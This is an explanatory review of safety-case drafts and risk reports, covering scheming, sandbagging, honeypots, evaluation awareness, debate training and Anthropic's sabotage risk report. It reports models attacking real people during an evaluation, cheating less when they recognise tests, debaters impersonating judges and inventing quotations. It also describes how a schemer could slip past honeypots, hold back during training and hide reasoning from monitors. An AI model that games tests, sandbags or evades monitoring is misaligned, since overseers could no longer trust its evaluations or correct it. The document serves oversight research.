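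Even perfect safeguards prevent misuse only of the model they are applied to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that they are still worth having because they delay a dangerous capability from becoming cheap and widely available, giving defenders time to prepare. The delay may be short. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026 whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on its narrow hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. Users can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

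The calculation counts only the harm that the developer's own assistant adds. If attackers in the example could download a model as capable as the unprotected assistant, the baseline would rise from 75 deaths per year to 960. The developer's assistant would then add no harm and would pass with or without safeguards, even though far more people would be dying.

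## Drafts that argue a model is not secretly working against its developer

In the drafts about misuse, the attacker is a person, but once a model can plan on its own, a developer also has to consider that the model might be the attacker and might hide this during testing. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) and Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) set out what a safety case against this danger would need. Both depend at important points on how a model behaves in tests, and models have since become much better at recognising when they are being tested.

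### Dividing up the risk

Balesni and colleagues, many of them at Apollo Research, count a model as a schemer even if it starts scheming only after release, whereas earlier writers had mostly used the term for models that deceive during training. A schemer could do serious damage before the public used it. A model helping with a company's research, for example, might tamper with its successor's training data or misreport the results of a safety experiment. The safety case therefore has to cover testing and internal use as well as release.

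They split the risk into three factors:

P(catastrophe through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(catastrophe | will scheme)

The vertical bar means "given that". If the factors were 50 percent, 10 percent and 1 percent, the risk would be one in 2,000. A developer can show that the risk is small by showing that any one factor is tiny. Balesni and colleagues expect any actual numbers to be badly calibrated, and use the formula mainly to organise the arguments.

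| Argument | Factor it concerns | Main evidence | An assumption that remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming inability | Can scheme | The model fails tests of the reasoning that scheming requires | The tests bring out the best the model can do |
| Harm inability | Catastrophe, given scheming | The model fails tests of sabotage, hacking and self-replication | The tests cover every dangerous ability |
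| Harm control | Catastrophe, given scheming | Restrictions hold when a red team plays the part of the model | The red team is better at this than the model |
| Alignment via evaluation | Will scheme, given that it can | The model behaves well when it has chances to misbehave | It is not just pretending |
| Alignment via training | Will scheme, given that it can | The training lacks properties that led to scheming in experiments | Researchers have checked most of the properties that matter |

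Only the two alignment arguments are meant to show that the model isn't working against its developer. Balesni and colleagues give them only a supporting role, because researchers disagree about how to make such an argument strong and whether that is possible at all. A safety case that followed their plan would mostly show that the model couldn't do much harm even if it were scheming.

The most convenient argument would be that the model can't scheme, since it would then need no further investigation. To scheme, a model must realise that somebody with opposing goals has power over it. It must then play along, evade their oversight, or try to change their goals. Testers would want to know whether the model can reason this way only in writing that a monitor would understand, or also in disguised writing or entirely inside its own computations. In 2024 Balesni and colleagues thought the best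 models were on the verge of such reasoning, in a form that was still easy to oversee.

Even if a model can't scheme, somebody might have planted harmful behaviour in it. Researchers have trained a model to insert security flaws into code under certain conditions, which it could do without any plan of its own. The developer would need separate evidence that nobody had tampered with the training data, or that the model could do no serious harm anyway.

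### Models that fail on purpose

A model could undermine both inability arguments by sandbagging. This is a bigger threat here than in the misuse drafts because a scheming model has a reason to get low scores. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers the possibility that a model might underperform to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

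Balesni and colleagues suggest the developer could show that the model is too weak to underperform deliberately. This argument is circular when the test measures the abilities that deliberate underperformance requires. The developer could also read the model's reasoning for signs that it intends to fail, provided the model can't disguise or hide that reasoning.

Their most developed suggestion is to fine-tune the model on correct solutions, as in the cyber template, but only for half of the tasks, and then test it on the other half. The two halves have to be alike, which is easy to arrange for multiple-choice questions. In a task with many steps, however, the model's earlier steps become part of its input, and it might detect that they differ from the examples and start failing again.

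The examples also have to suit the model. Suppose a model solves physics problems best by writing simulations, but its trainers show it only solutions that derive the exact answer with algebra. After this training it may use algebra every time and score worse than it could have. The testers would underestimate the model even if it was not deliberately underperforming. They would also underestimate it if the example solutions came from another model that was deliberately underperforming.

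A developer can check for deliberate underperformance by looking for a sudden drop in scores across a series of increasingly large models, but this works only if the ability being tested normally grows smoothly with size. In December 2025 AISI published the results of an "auditing game" that compared ten methods of detecting such underperformance, so discussion of these methods no longer has to be purely theoretical.

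### Giving the model a chance to misbehave

Testers can examine whether a model *will* scheme by putting it in a honeypot, a fake situation that would tempt a schemer to give itself away. For example, the model might find what looks like a real opportunity to copy its weights to an outside server or switch off some of its monitoring. If it declines many varied opportunities of this kind, that is some evidence that it has no hidden goals.

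A scheming model could decline an opportunity to misbehave because it recognises the test. Balesni and colleagues point out that it could also pass the test without recognising it. It might believe the opportunity is real but judge it too risky. Or it might take good opportunities only rarely, say once in 10,000, because it expects to be in use for much longer than it is tested.

A schemer that uses this last strategy and misbehaves once in 10,000 opportunities has about a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 honeypots without misbehaving. Testers would need roughly 30,000 honeypots to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If the model then met 100,000 real opportunities, it would misbehave about ten times.

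Balesni and colleagues tried their arguments on an imaginary AI agent that prepares training data inside an AI company. The agent might poison the data so that models trained on it would misdirect payments. In the invented results, the agent does too well on tests of scheming reasoning for the developer to claim that it can't scheme. When testers tell it to carry out the attack in a simulation, it succeeds about half the time, so the developer can't claim that it is harmless either. The safety case therefore rests on control measures, with honeypots as support. The agent acts safely in 99.9 percent of 1,000 honeypots, and a detector trained on its internals finds no sign that it is faking.

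The developer in the story counts this as a success and concludes that the rate of misbehaviour is at most 0.1 percent. That limit seems too low, because one bad result in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate several times higher. Also, if an agent has taken even one apparent opportunity to disable its oversight, somebody should find out why before adding the result to a safety case.

### The argument from a model's internals

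Anthropic's ASL-4 sketches are about a hypothetical developer with a more capable model. ASL-4 was a level in Anthropic's safety policy that the company had not yet defined, but expected to cover models able, for example, to do AI research autonomously. The hypothetical developer can't rule out that its model is able to sabotage the developer's work, behave differently in tests than in use, or undermine safety checks it takes part in. The researcher who wrote the sketches thought none of them fully dealt with these threats. One sketch relies on control, and the other two try to learn about the model itself, from its internals or its training.

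When a model processes text, it produces huge numbers of intermediate values called activations. Researchers can train a simpler network to break these down into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept, such as deception. In the internals sketch, the developer claims to see enough of the model's thinking through these features to rule out sabotage. It claims the model cannot carry out sabotage without activating features that a monitor watches, and cannot behave differently in tests without being found out.

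The developer would start by listing concepts related to sabotage and finding the features that correspond to them. Features for deception in general would be a moderate concern, since they often appear in harmless conversations. A feature for intending to carry out a harmful plan would be a high concern, and its appearance would end the session. If such features appeared more than a handful of times, the developer would withdraw the model. The developer would never use the features in training, because that might teach the model to suppress them.

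The developer would then check the features on three "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. The worrying features should appear every time one of these models misbehaves, but not in harmless situations. Switching the features off should stop the misbehaviour, which would show that they help to cause it. Finally, a red team would build more misaligned models to test whether the developer's whole procedure caught them.

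The sketch also contains an experiment for catching a model that behaves well only in tests. Testers give the model the same task twice, telling it once that it is in a test and once that it is talking to a real person and nobody is watching. Both times, they strengthen features in the model associated with treating a statement as true, so that it acts as if it believed what they told it. If it performs no better and behaves no worse when it "believes" that nobody is watching, it probably wasn't adjusting its behaviour to the test.

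The author listed many gaps. A feature for harmful intentions may well activate when the model is writing a story about Voldemort, and this may be hard to tell apart from a real plan. The set of features may be incomplete. The model's internal representations may shift over a long conversation, changing what the features mean. Strengthening the truth features may put the model in such an unusual state that it detects something odd or stops behaving normally.

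The model organisms look like the most serious weakness, because nearly all the evidence that the features work comes from them. They are difficult to make, so a developer will have only a few, and misalignment that arises on its own may look quite different inside a model. The author also didn't know what should count as beating the red team. If the developer misses one misaligned model, improves its procedure and catches all the later ones, it may have learned to find misalignment in general, or only the kinds this red team makes.

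### The argument from what training rewarded

In the incentives sketch, the developer has a more limited aim. It wants a model it can trust to check other models' work, and tries to show that one stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, didn't make this model deceptive. In that stage, a second model trained on human preferences scores the answers, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Anthropic's author describes the pretrained model as a mixture of many characters, some of which may be deceptive. The deceptive characters might score higher and gradually come to dominate the mixture.

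In the planned experiment, the developer gives the model a private scratchpad where it can reason before answering. The scoring model never sees this scratchpad. The developer adjusts the model until it reasons deceptively between 10 and 90 percent of the time, so that there are plenty of examples of both deceptive and honest reasoning. A weaker model then labels each scratchpad deceptive or honest, and the developer compares the scores of the answers in the two groups.

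An average score could hide a type of deception that training rewards. Suppose the average is 6 out of 10 for honest answers and 5 for deceptive ones, but 7 for the few in which the model lies about having checked its work. Training would then discourage deception overall while making that particular lie more common. In the sketch, the developer therefore groups the scratchpads by type of deception and checks that no group scores better than the average honest group. The developer then continues the training and checks that deception becomes rarer.

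If everything goes as hoped, the developer can conclude that this training doesn't reward deception. To get from there to a trustworthy model, it needs three assumptions that the author found plausible but not watertight:

- The pretrained model wasn't already consistently deceptive in the relevant tasks.
- If training rewards deceptive reasoning inside the model, it also rewards deceptive reasoning in the scratchpad.
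- Any change that makes the model more deceptive in use also shows up during this training.

The last assumption could fail if, for example, training made the model plan more, and the planning turned into scheming only in situations the training never covered. The scratchpad may also misrepresent the model's reasoning, and adjusting the model to write deceptive scratchpads could make this more likely. If the model was already deceptive 1 percent of the time and the training neither rewards nor punishes this, it may stay that way. That rate might be acceptable for a model that only grades tests, since the deception could change the results by at most 1 percent.

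Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, have since shown that training data can pass a safety screen and still produce a misaligned model. The draft had also excluded the most capable models, which its author expected to have long-horizon training in areas like programming. That training would be harder to analyse, and it is the kind a developer would most want to know about.

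### How much a passed test proves

All of these arguments are weaker if a model can tell when it is being tested. It may sandbag on capability tests, and IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how it may also act more honest and cooperative in tests of its dispositions than it would in use. In both cases, the developer gets the result it hoped for, but that result is weaker evidence than it seems.

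Bayes' rule makes this precise. Suppose the developer starts with some odds that the model is honest rather than scheming. After the model passes a test, the new odds are

new odds = old odds × P(pass | honest) / P(pass | scheming)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A pass is strong evidence of honesty if this ratio is large, and no evidence either way if it equals 1.

In an invented example, a model has a 10 percent chance of being a schemer. An honest model always passes the test. A schemer always passes if it recognises the test, and has a 5 percent chance of passing otherwise. A pass lowers the chance that the model is a schemer to about 0.6 percent if a schemer never recognises the test, but only to about 5.5 percent if it recognises the test half the time.

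| Share of tests a schemer recognises | Chance that a schemer passes | Likelihood ratio | Chance of scheming after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 1.9 | 5.5% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 1.10 | 9.1% |
| 96% | 96.2% | 1.04 | 9.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |

One pass lowers the estimated chance of scheming from 10 percent to well under 1 percent if a scheming model never recognizes the test, but barely lowers it if the model recognizes the test 96 percent of the time.

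At 96 percent recognition, the developer would need 78 passes to provide as much evidence as the single pass in the top row, assuming that the model's chance of recognising each test was independent of the others. But if the same people built all the tests with the same tools, a model that has spotted what is artificial about one will probably spot it in the rest, and the 78 passes may provide little more evidence than one.

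In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured the same effect for ordinary cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, placed in a honeypot where it could take a forbidden shortcut, did so in 34 percent of attempts. When peralice added a line to the prompt identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent.

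Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model never cheats or cheats as often as Fable 5.2. Ten clean attempts in a row would favour the first possibility by a factor of about 64 without the added line, but only about two with it. This suggests that making a test too obvious could make its results much less informative, though the comparison covers a single environment, and peralice stresses that the work took only a couple of days and is tentative.

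During a hacking evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think the situation isn't real.

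### How often models recognise tests

AISI published its latest results in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96 percent of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, the type of test on which a case against scheming would rely.

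This doesn't mean that the bottom rows of the table describe Mythos 5.2. A model may consider whether it is being tested and reject the idea, or behave as it would have anyway. It might also suspect a test during real work, in which case a schemer would have to behave well there too. To fill in the table, the developer needs to know how well the model tells tests from real use and what it does differently as a result.

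Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied at OpenAI whether six models respected warnings they came across during long tasks, both in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use. The models' suspicions that they were being tested were far from random. Their written reasoning mentioned a test in 57 to 84 percent of test runs, depending on the model, but in only 5 to 24 percent of cases from real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

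Surprisingly, all six models behaved worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The cause seems to be how they interpreted the test's purpose. Models that correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings succeeded 61 percent of the time. Those that identified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded 23 percent of the time, perhaps because they treated the warning as a trick. In a further experiment, telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

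So recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better, and a developer could underestimate its model's safety as well as overestimate it. This does little to support a safety case, because the results depended partly on how well the models guessed the test's purpose. A more capable model will presumably guess right more often, so its score could rise without any change in how it treats warnings in real work. Hsu and Arnesen matched tests to real cases only approximately, and six models are too few for firm conclusions.

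Other measurements also suggest that models increasingly recognize tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts. That figure isn't directly comparable with AISI's 96 percent because the tests were different. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model recognized it was being evaluated. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

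### Better tests and other kinds of evidence

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Kumari reports that Anthropic now builds some of its scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. This can work for a while. In late 2025, several leading models were close to chance at telling researchers' simulated coding sessions from real ones. AISI has since expanded its own simulations of work inside AI companies, which it uses to test whether Claude models sabotage safety research.

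OpenAI found that newer models more easily notice synthetic data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. Models can recognize even a simulation based on a real conversation if its tools return something implausible. An environment that convinced one generation of models may therefore look artificial to the next, Infobae reports. A developer would have to show for each new model that its tests were still convincing.

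Another approach is to accept that models will recognise tests and train them to behave the same way regardless. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its constitution, which sets out how the model should behave. If the training worked, it would not matter that models recognised tests, but the developer would still have to show that it had worked. peralice's results are not encouraging. On a broader set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of attempts, against about 30 percent for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But peralice's impression was that the two lie, overclaim and exploit weak grading about equally often, so much of Fable's better score may come from recognising honeypots and behaving better in them.

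Evidence from a model's internals could address the problem more directly, because a detector might find a hidden intention even when the model behaves perfectly. Suppose the developer in the worked example with 96 percent recognition also has a detector that catches 80 percent of schemers, whether or not they recognise the test, and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes the test and the detector finds nothing, the chance of scheming falls to about 2 percent. If the detector catches only 10 percent of schemers, the chance stays close to 9 percent. Nobody knows where in this range today's detectors fall, because researchers have no confirmed natural schemers to test them on.

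Researchers have made progress since the 2024 sketch, though. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, they regularly found internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning contained no hint of them. This is roughly the kind of detection the internals sketch proposed, and it worked in a model that nobody had deliberately made misaligned. The finding doesn't show how often the same methods would miss misbehavior.

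Anthropic also uses a model's internals to measure how often it recognises a test. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts from an automated audit contained internal evidence both that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a developer needs this information to judge how much weight to give a passed test. The experiment with the truth features in Anthropic's own sketch was meant to supply it.

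Reading a model's written reasoning is easier than examining its internals, but it may not stay useful for long. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also watch how models behave in real use, where there is no test for them to recognise. This would catch a model that misbehaves regularly, but it is much less useful against a schemer waiting for one especially good opportunity, since the developer might see nothing wrong until the model took it.

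## A draft that argues from the training method: honesty through debate

If a model's behaviour in tests proves little, a developer might instead argue from how it trained the model. Anthropic tried this in its incentives sketch, for one stage of ordinary training. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) propose changing the training itself so that a model does best by giving correct answers, even when nobody can check them directly. Theirs was the first detailed sketch of a trustworthiness argument, and the first to use theory about training as its main evidence. They don't think the argument is strong with current techniques.

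### A game in which lying should lose

Training with human feedback works badly once people can't tell good answers from bad ones, because it then rewards answers that only look good. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two copies of a model argue against each other instead. The copies take turns making short statements, a human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

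*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a single step, which uses a software library. The defender quotes the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. A human judge can quickly check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

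A full argument about the program would be a huge tree of claims and counterclaims, but the debate follows only one branch. If the defender's answer is false, at least one claim further down must be false too, and a good opponent steers the debate towards it. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes many problems far too hard to solve directly. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real model has.

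### From the game to a safety case

The sketch is about a slightly superhuman model that does research inside an AI company. One copy advises the staff and can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for 12 hours at a time, on questions that would take people a week or two, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. Buhl and colleagues focus on the danger that this second copy sabotages research, for instance by faking results. They use "honest" to mean only that the model's answers are correct.

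| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a developer could offer today |
|---|---|---|
| The model has become good at the game | Proof that good players can exist within realistic computing limits; rewards that have levelled off; a guarantee that the model didn't hold back | A proof for some kinds of argument, and training records, but no guarantee |
| A model that is good at the game is nearly always correct | Proof that honesty wins; trials showing that judges make few systematic errors | A proof for some kinds of argument, and trials on questions with known answers |
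| It stays that way in use | Continued training, in which debates evaluate every answer and action | A working set-up, which relies on the same proofs and judges |
| Its remaining errors can't add up to a disaster | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take; evidence that separate runs can't coordinate | Expert judgement and a calculation |

Theorists working on debate had mostly asked which rules would make honesty the best strategy. A safety case is about a particular trained model, so Buhl and colleagues also had to ask whether training would find that strategy and whether the model would keep using it afterwards. Their evidence that training can find it, which they call weak, is a result about a much simpler type of game. They left the evidence boxes blank for two claims. The first, which they describe as mostly a hunch, is that the main thing that could go wrong in training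 is the model holding back. The second is that small errors along the way won't change the outcome of a debate.

Drafting also revealed that a debater could cheat by defining a term differently in different parts of its argument. A judge who sees only the final dispute wouldn't notice. Some versions of debate prevent this with cross-examination, but the version in the sketch does not.

### Flaws that neither side can find

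The best-known problem with debate is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it came up in experiments with human debaters.

Suppose the defender claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors could take longer than anyone can wait. The defender splits the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. The challenger knows that one of these claims is false but has to guess which, and then guess again when the defender splits the chosen range into ten more. It will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim, and lose.

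Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a repair called prover-estimator debate, in which the challenger gives a probability for each part of the argument instead of having to find the flaw. Here it gives a 90 percent chance that any particular range contains no factors. The defender must then pick a range and say whether that figure is too high or too low. It earns a reward only if it is right, in proportion to how far off the figure is. Since the defender doesn't know where the factor is either, it can gain very little.

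The repair also lets the challenger defeat a sound argument by doubting many of its parts a little. An honest defender therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small errors in its parts. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a chance e of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × e of being wrong. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 out of 99 do, one mistake among those 50 is enough, so ρ is 50. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but doesn't make it less safe.

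Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if training reaches the game's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the defender answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. The proof requires the model to have a stable argument, and to be able to answer every part of it, for all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim. With ρ = 4 and three splits, a guarantee of 95 percent accuracy allows one unsuitable question in 25,600, and a guarantee of 99.9 percent allows one in 1.28 million. Nobody knows whether questions in AI research come close to meeting this requirement. The computing the challenger needs also grows very fast with the number of parts in each split. The formula for it contains a factor of 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

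The sketch depended on this proof before it had appeared. An early preprint of the proof had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who have since become coauthors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. A developer that had relied on the preprint would have had a gap in its safety case without knowing it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since given a simpler version that works for the same kinds of argument. The defender loses at once if its argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise the challenger picks a part at random, favouring those the argument depends on most. If the defender is wrong about the drug, a supporting study picked this way has at least a one in four chance of being false. After three splits, the chance of ending at a false claim is at least one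 in 64, so about 290 debates would have a 99 percent chance of exposing the defender. With 99 parts in each split, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. Honesty is also the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. The earlier proof showed this only for the average over many questions.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. The number of questions such a protocol needs grows as ρ^d. If all 99 parts of an argument have to be true, ρ is 99 and there is no shortcut. Debate is therefore promising for conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, but much less so for long chains of reasoning in which one mistake invalidates the conclusion. Such chains are common in AI research, although computers can check some of them directly.

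### Models that hold back during training

Training can reinforce only what a model tries. A model might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it, and training would then never reward that argument. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The rewards would level off as usual, and the developer would think the model had learned to debate as well as it could.

Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, and admit that nobody knows how to get them. One of their ideas is to freeze the defender and train the challenger further. If the defender's rewards don't fall against the stronger opponent, it probably wasn't holding back. But the challenger is a copy of the same model and might be holding back too.

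This part of the draft makes the problem of scheming more manageable, because the developer only has to show that the model is pursuing the reward it was offered, without defining or finding a hidden goal. But showing this helps only if the reward is a good one, which requires reliable judges.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind provide some indirect evidence in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They instructed a model to give wrong answers to maths problems and then trained it through debate. The model learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a model that was never given it. They call this a relatively mild test. The instructed model evidently still tried correct answers often enough for the training to reward them, whereas a model that was hacking its exploration would avoid doing so. Brown, Kirch and colleagues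 set out to build a closer imitation of such a model, one that persistently underperforms on some debate topics but not on others.

### When the judge is wrong

Random mistakes by the judge should even out over training, but systematic ones are dangerous because the debaters can learn to exploit them. The sketch also replaces the human judge with a model that simulates one, so the developer has to show both that people judge debates well and that the simulation is accurate.

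Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser arguing for one answer produced no improvement. The gain from debate is encouraging, but guessing would have given 50 percent. A weighted vote of several people raised accuracy to 65.3 percent.

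Debate had mixed results with AI judges. In one comparison it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Neither model was simulating a human judge, so this doesn't refute the sketch, but a developer could hardly assume that results from trials with human judges also apply to the model that replaces those judges.

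Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three pairs, where the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairs the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. That does not fit easily with a theory that relies on many rounds, though the experiment involved no training.

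Kenton and colleagues did train a model with debate, using a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the trained model soon learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge, but adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The trained model's peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it, compared with 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers.

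In this experiment, success at debate went with somewhat better answers, but the critic did not learn to argue honestly. It learned to attack correct solutions even when instructed to confirm them, because it was rewarded for winning. When the judge was weakened further, it made up quotations. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. A limit of up to 150 words solved this problem but leaves less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

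All of this was on questions with known answers. Buhl and colleagues worry that some of what a good researcher knows, such as which experiment is worth running, comes from long experience and is hard to defend step by step. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a similar problem, that an AI's advantage over people may come less from computation than from facts it has learned and they haven't.

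### How many errors a setting can tolerate

Even if everything else works, the model will sometimes be wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict their argument to "low-stakes" settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage before the next round of training corrects the model. If D is the most that one decision can cost and k is the number of decisions between updates, then D × k must be small compared with everything at stake. Over T decisions, the total loss is at most of the order of

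Dk√T + Dε′T

where ε′ is the error rate that debate training leaves behind. The first term is the cost of adapting to new situations, and it grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The second is the steady cost of the remaining errors. Both are proportional to D, so the formula offers no comfort if a single decision can be catastrophic.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 0.1 percent of them are bad, an average of one per run. The chance of sabotage depends on how many bad actions sabotage requires and whether they are scattered at random or bunched together.

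| Bad actions needed for sabotage | Chance per run, if errors are scattered | Chance per run, if errors are bunched as much as the average allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 3 | 8% | 33% |
| 10 | 1 in 9 million | 10% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 1% |

*All figures are illustrative.*

An error rate of 0.1 percent is excellent if sabotage takes ten bad actions and the errors are scattered. If one bad action is enough, the same rate leads to disaster in most runs. To reduce the risk to one in a million per run, the developer would need an error rate of about one in a billion.

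The right-hand column matters because a scheming model would concentrate its errors. It could behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth, and its average error rate would still be 0.1 percent. The developer therefore needs a limit that holds within each run. Buhl and colleagues also require the finished paper to survive several separate debates before anyone uses it. They reset the data centre between runs so that errors can't accumulate, but note that copies of the same model might follow the same plan without communicating.

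Some harmful actions wouldn't count as errors. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has many correct arguments available and can choose the ones that also serve another purpose. In the protocol they analysed, the debater reports probabilities and can change each one slightly without losing. These changes can convey information unrelated to the question, and the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Buhl and colleagues had listed a similar worry, that a paper might mislead its readers over time without containing a false statement.

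They concede that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be in low-stakes settings. Retraining can't undo an irreversible mistake, so the developer would have to know in advance that the model would behave as well in new situations as in training. One of their suggestions is to debate each proposed action before the model takes it, and to generate many proposals to choose from. They think this might keep the error rate steady after deployment, but wouldn't be enough to make single errors tolerable.

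## Anthropic's risk reports and the outside reviews of them

Most of the drafts so far concern imaginary developers with invented test results. In October 2025 Anthropic published a comparable argument about Claude Opus 4, a model that people had been using for months. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy. According to a summary of a talk by Bowman (2025), *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the report took six months and information from hundreds of people, and was the first safety case about misalignment from a leading AI company.

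Anthropic's risk reports set out how much risk its models pose. They needn't conclude that the models are safe, but their reasoning is close to that of a safety case. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of the reports. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4. It also accepted a later conclusion about automated research, but said Anthropic hadn't given enough evidence for it.

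### How the pilot report arrives at a rating

Anthropic (2025) defines sabotage risk as the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". The definition leaves out harm that people cause with a model's help. It also leaves out everyday faults, such as flattering users or cheating on programming tests.

Anthropic analysed nine pathways to harm. Inside the company, the model might do slightly poor work across all safety research, spoil particular experiments, hide weaknesses in code, or tamper with training data to help later models. It might also leak company secrets, copy itself to outside computers, or keep an unauthorised copy of itself running on Anthropic's computers. Outside the company, it might sabotage research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

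Three general claims count against most of these pathways:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks, even when told to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next, although it may still misbehave in rare situations.

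One test behind the second claim gives the model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and the model must finish the side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it was completely unable to keep the side task out of its reasoning. But Anthropic was not confident that it had brought out the model's best performance.

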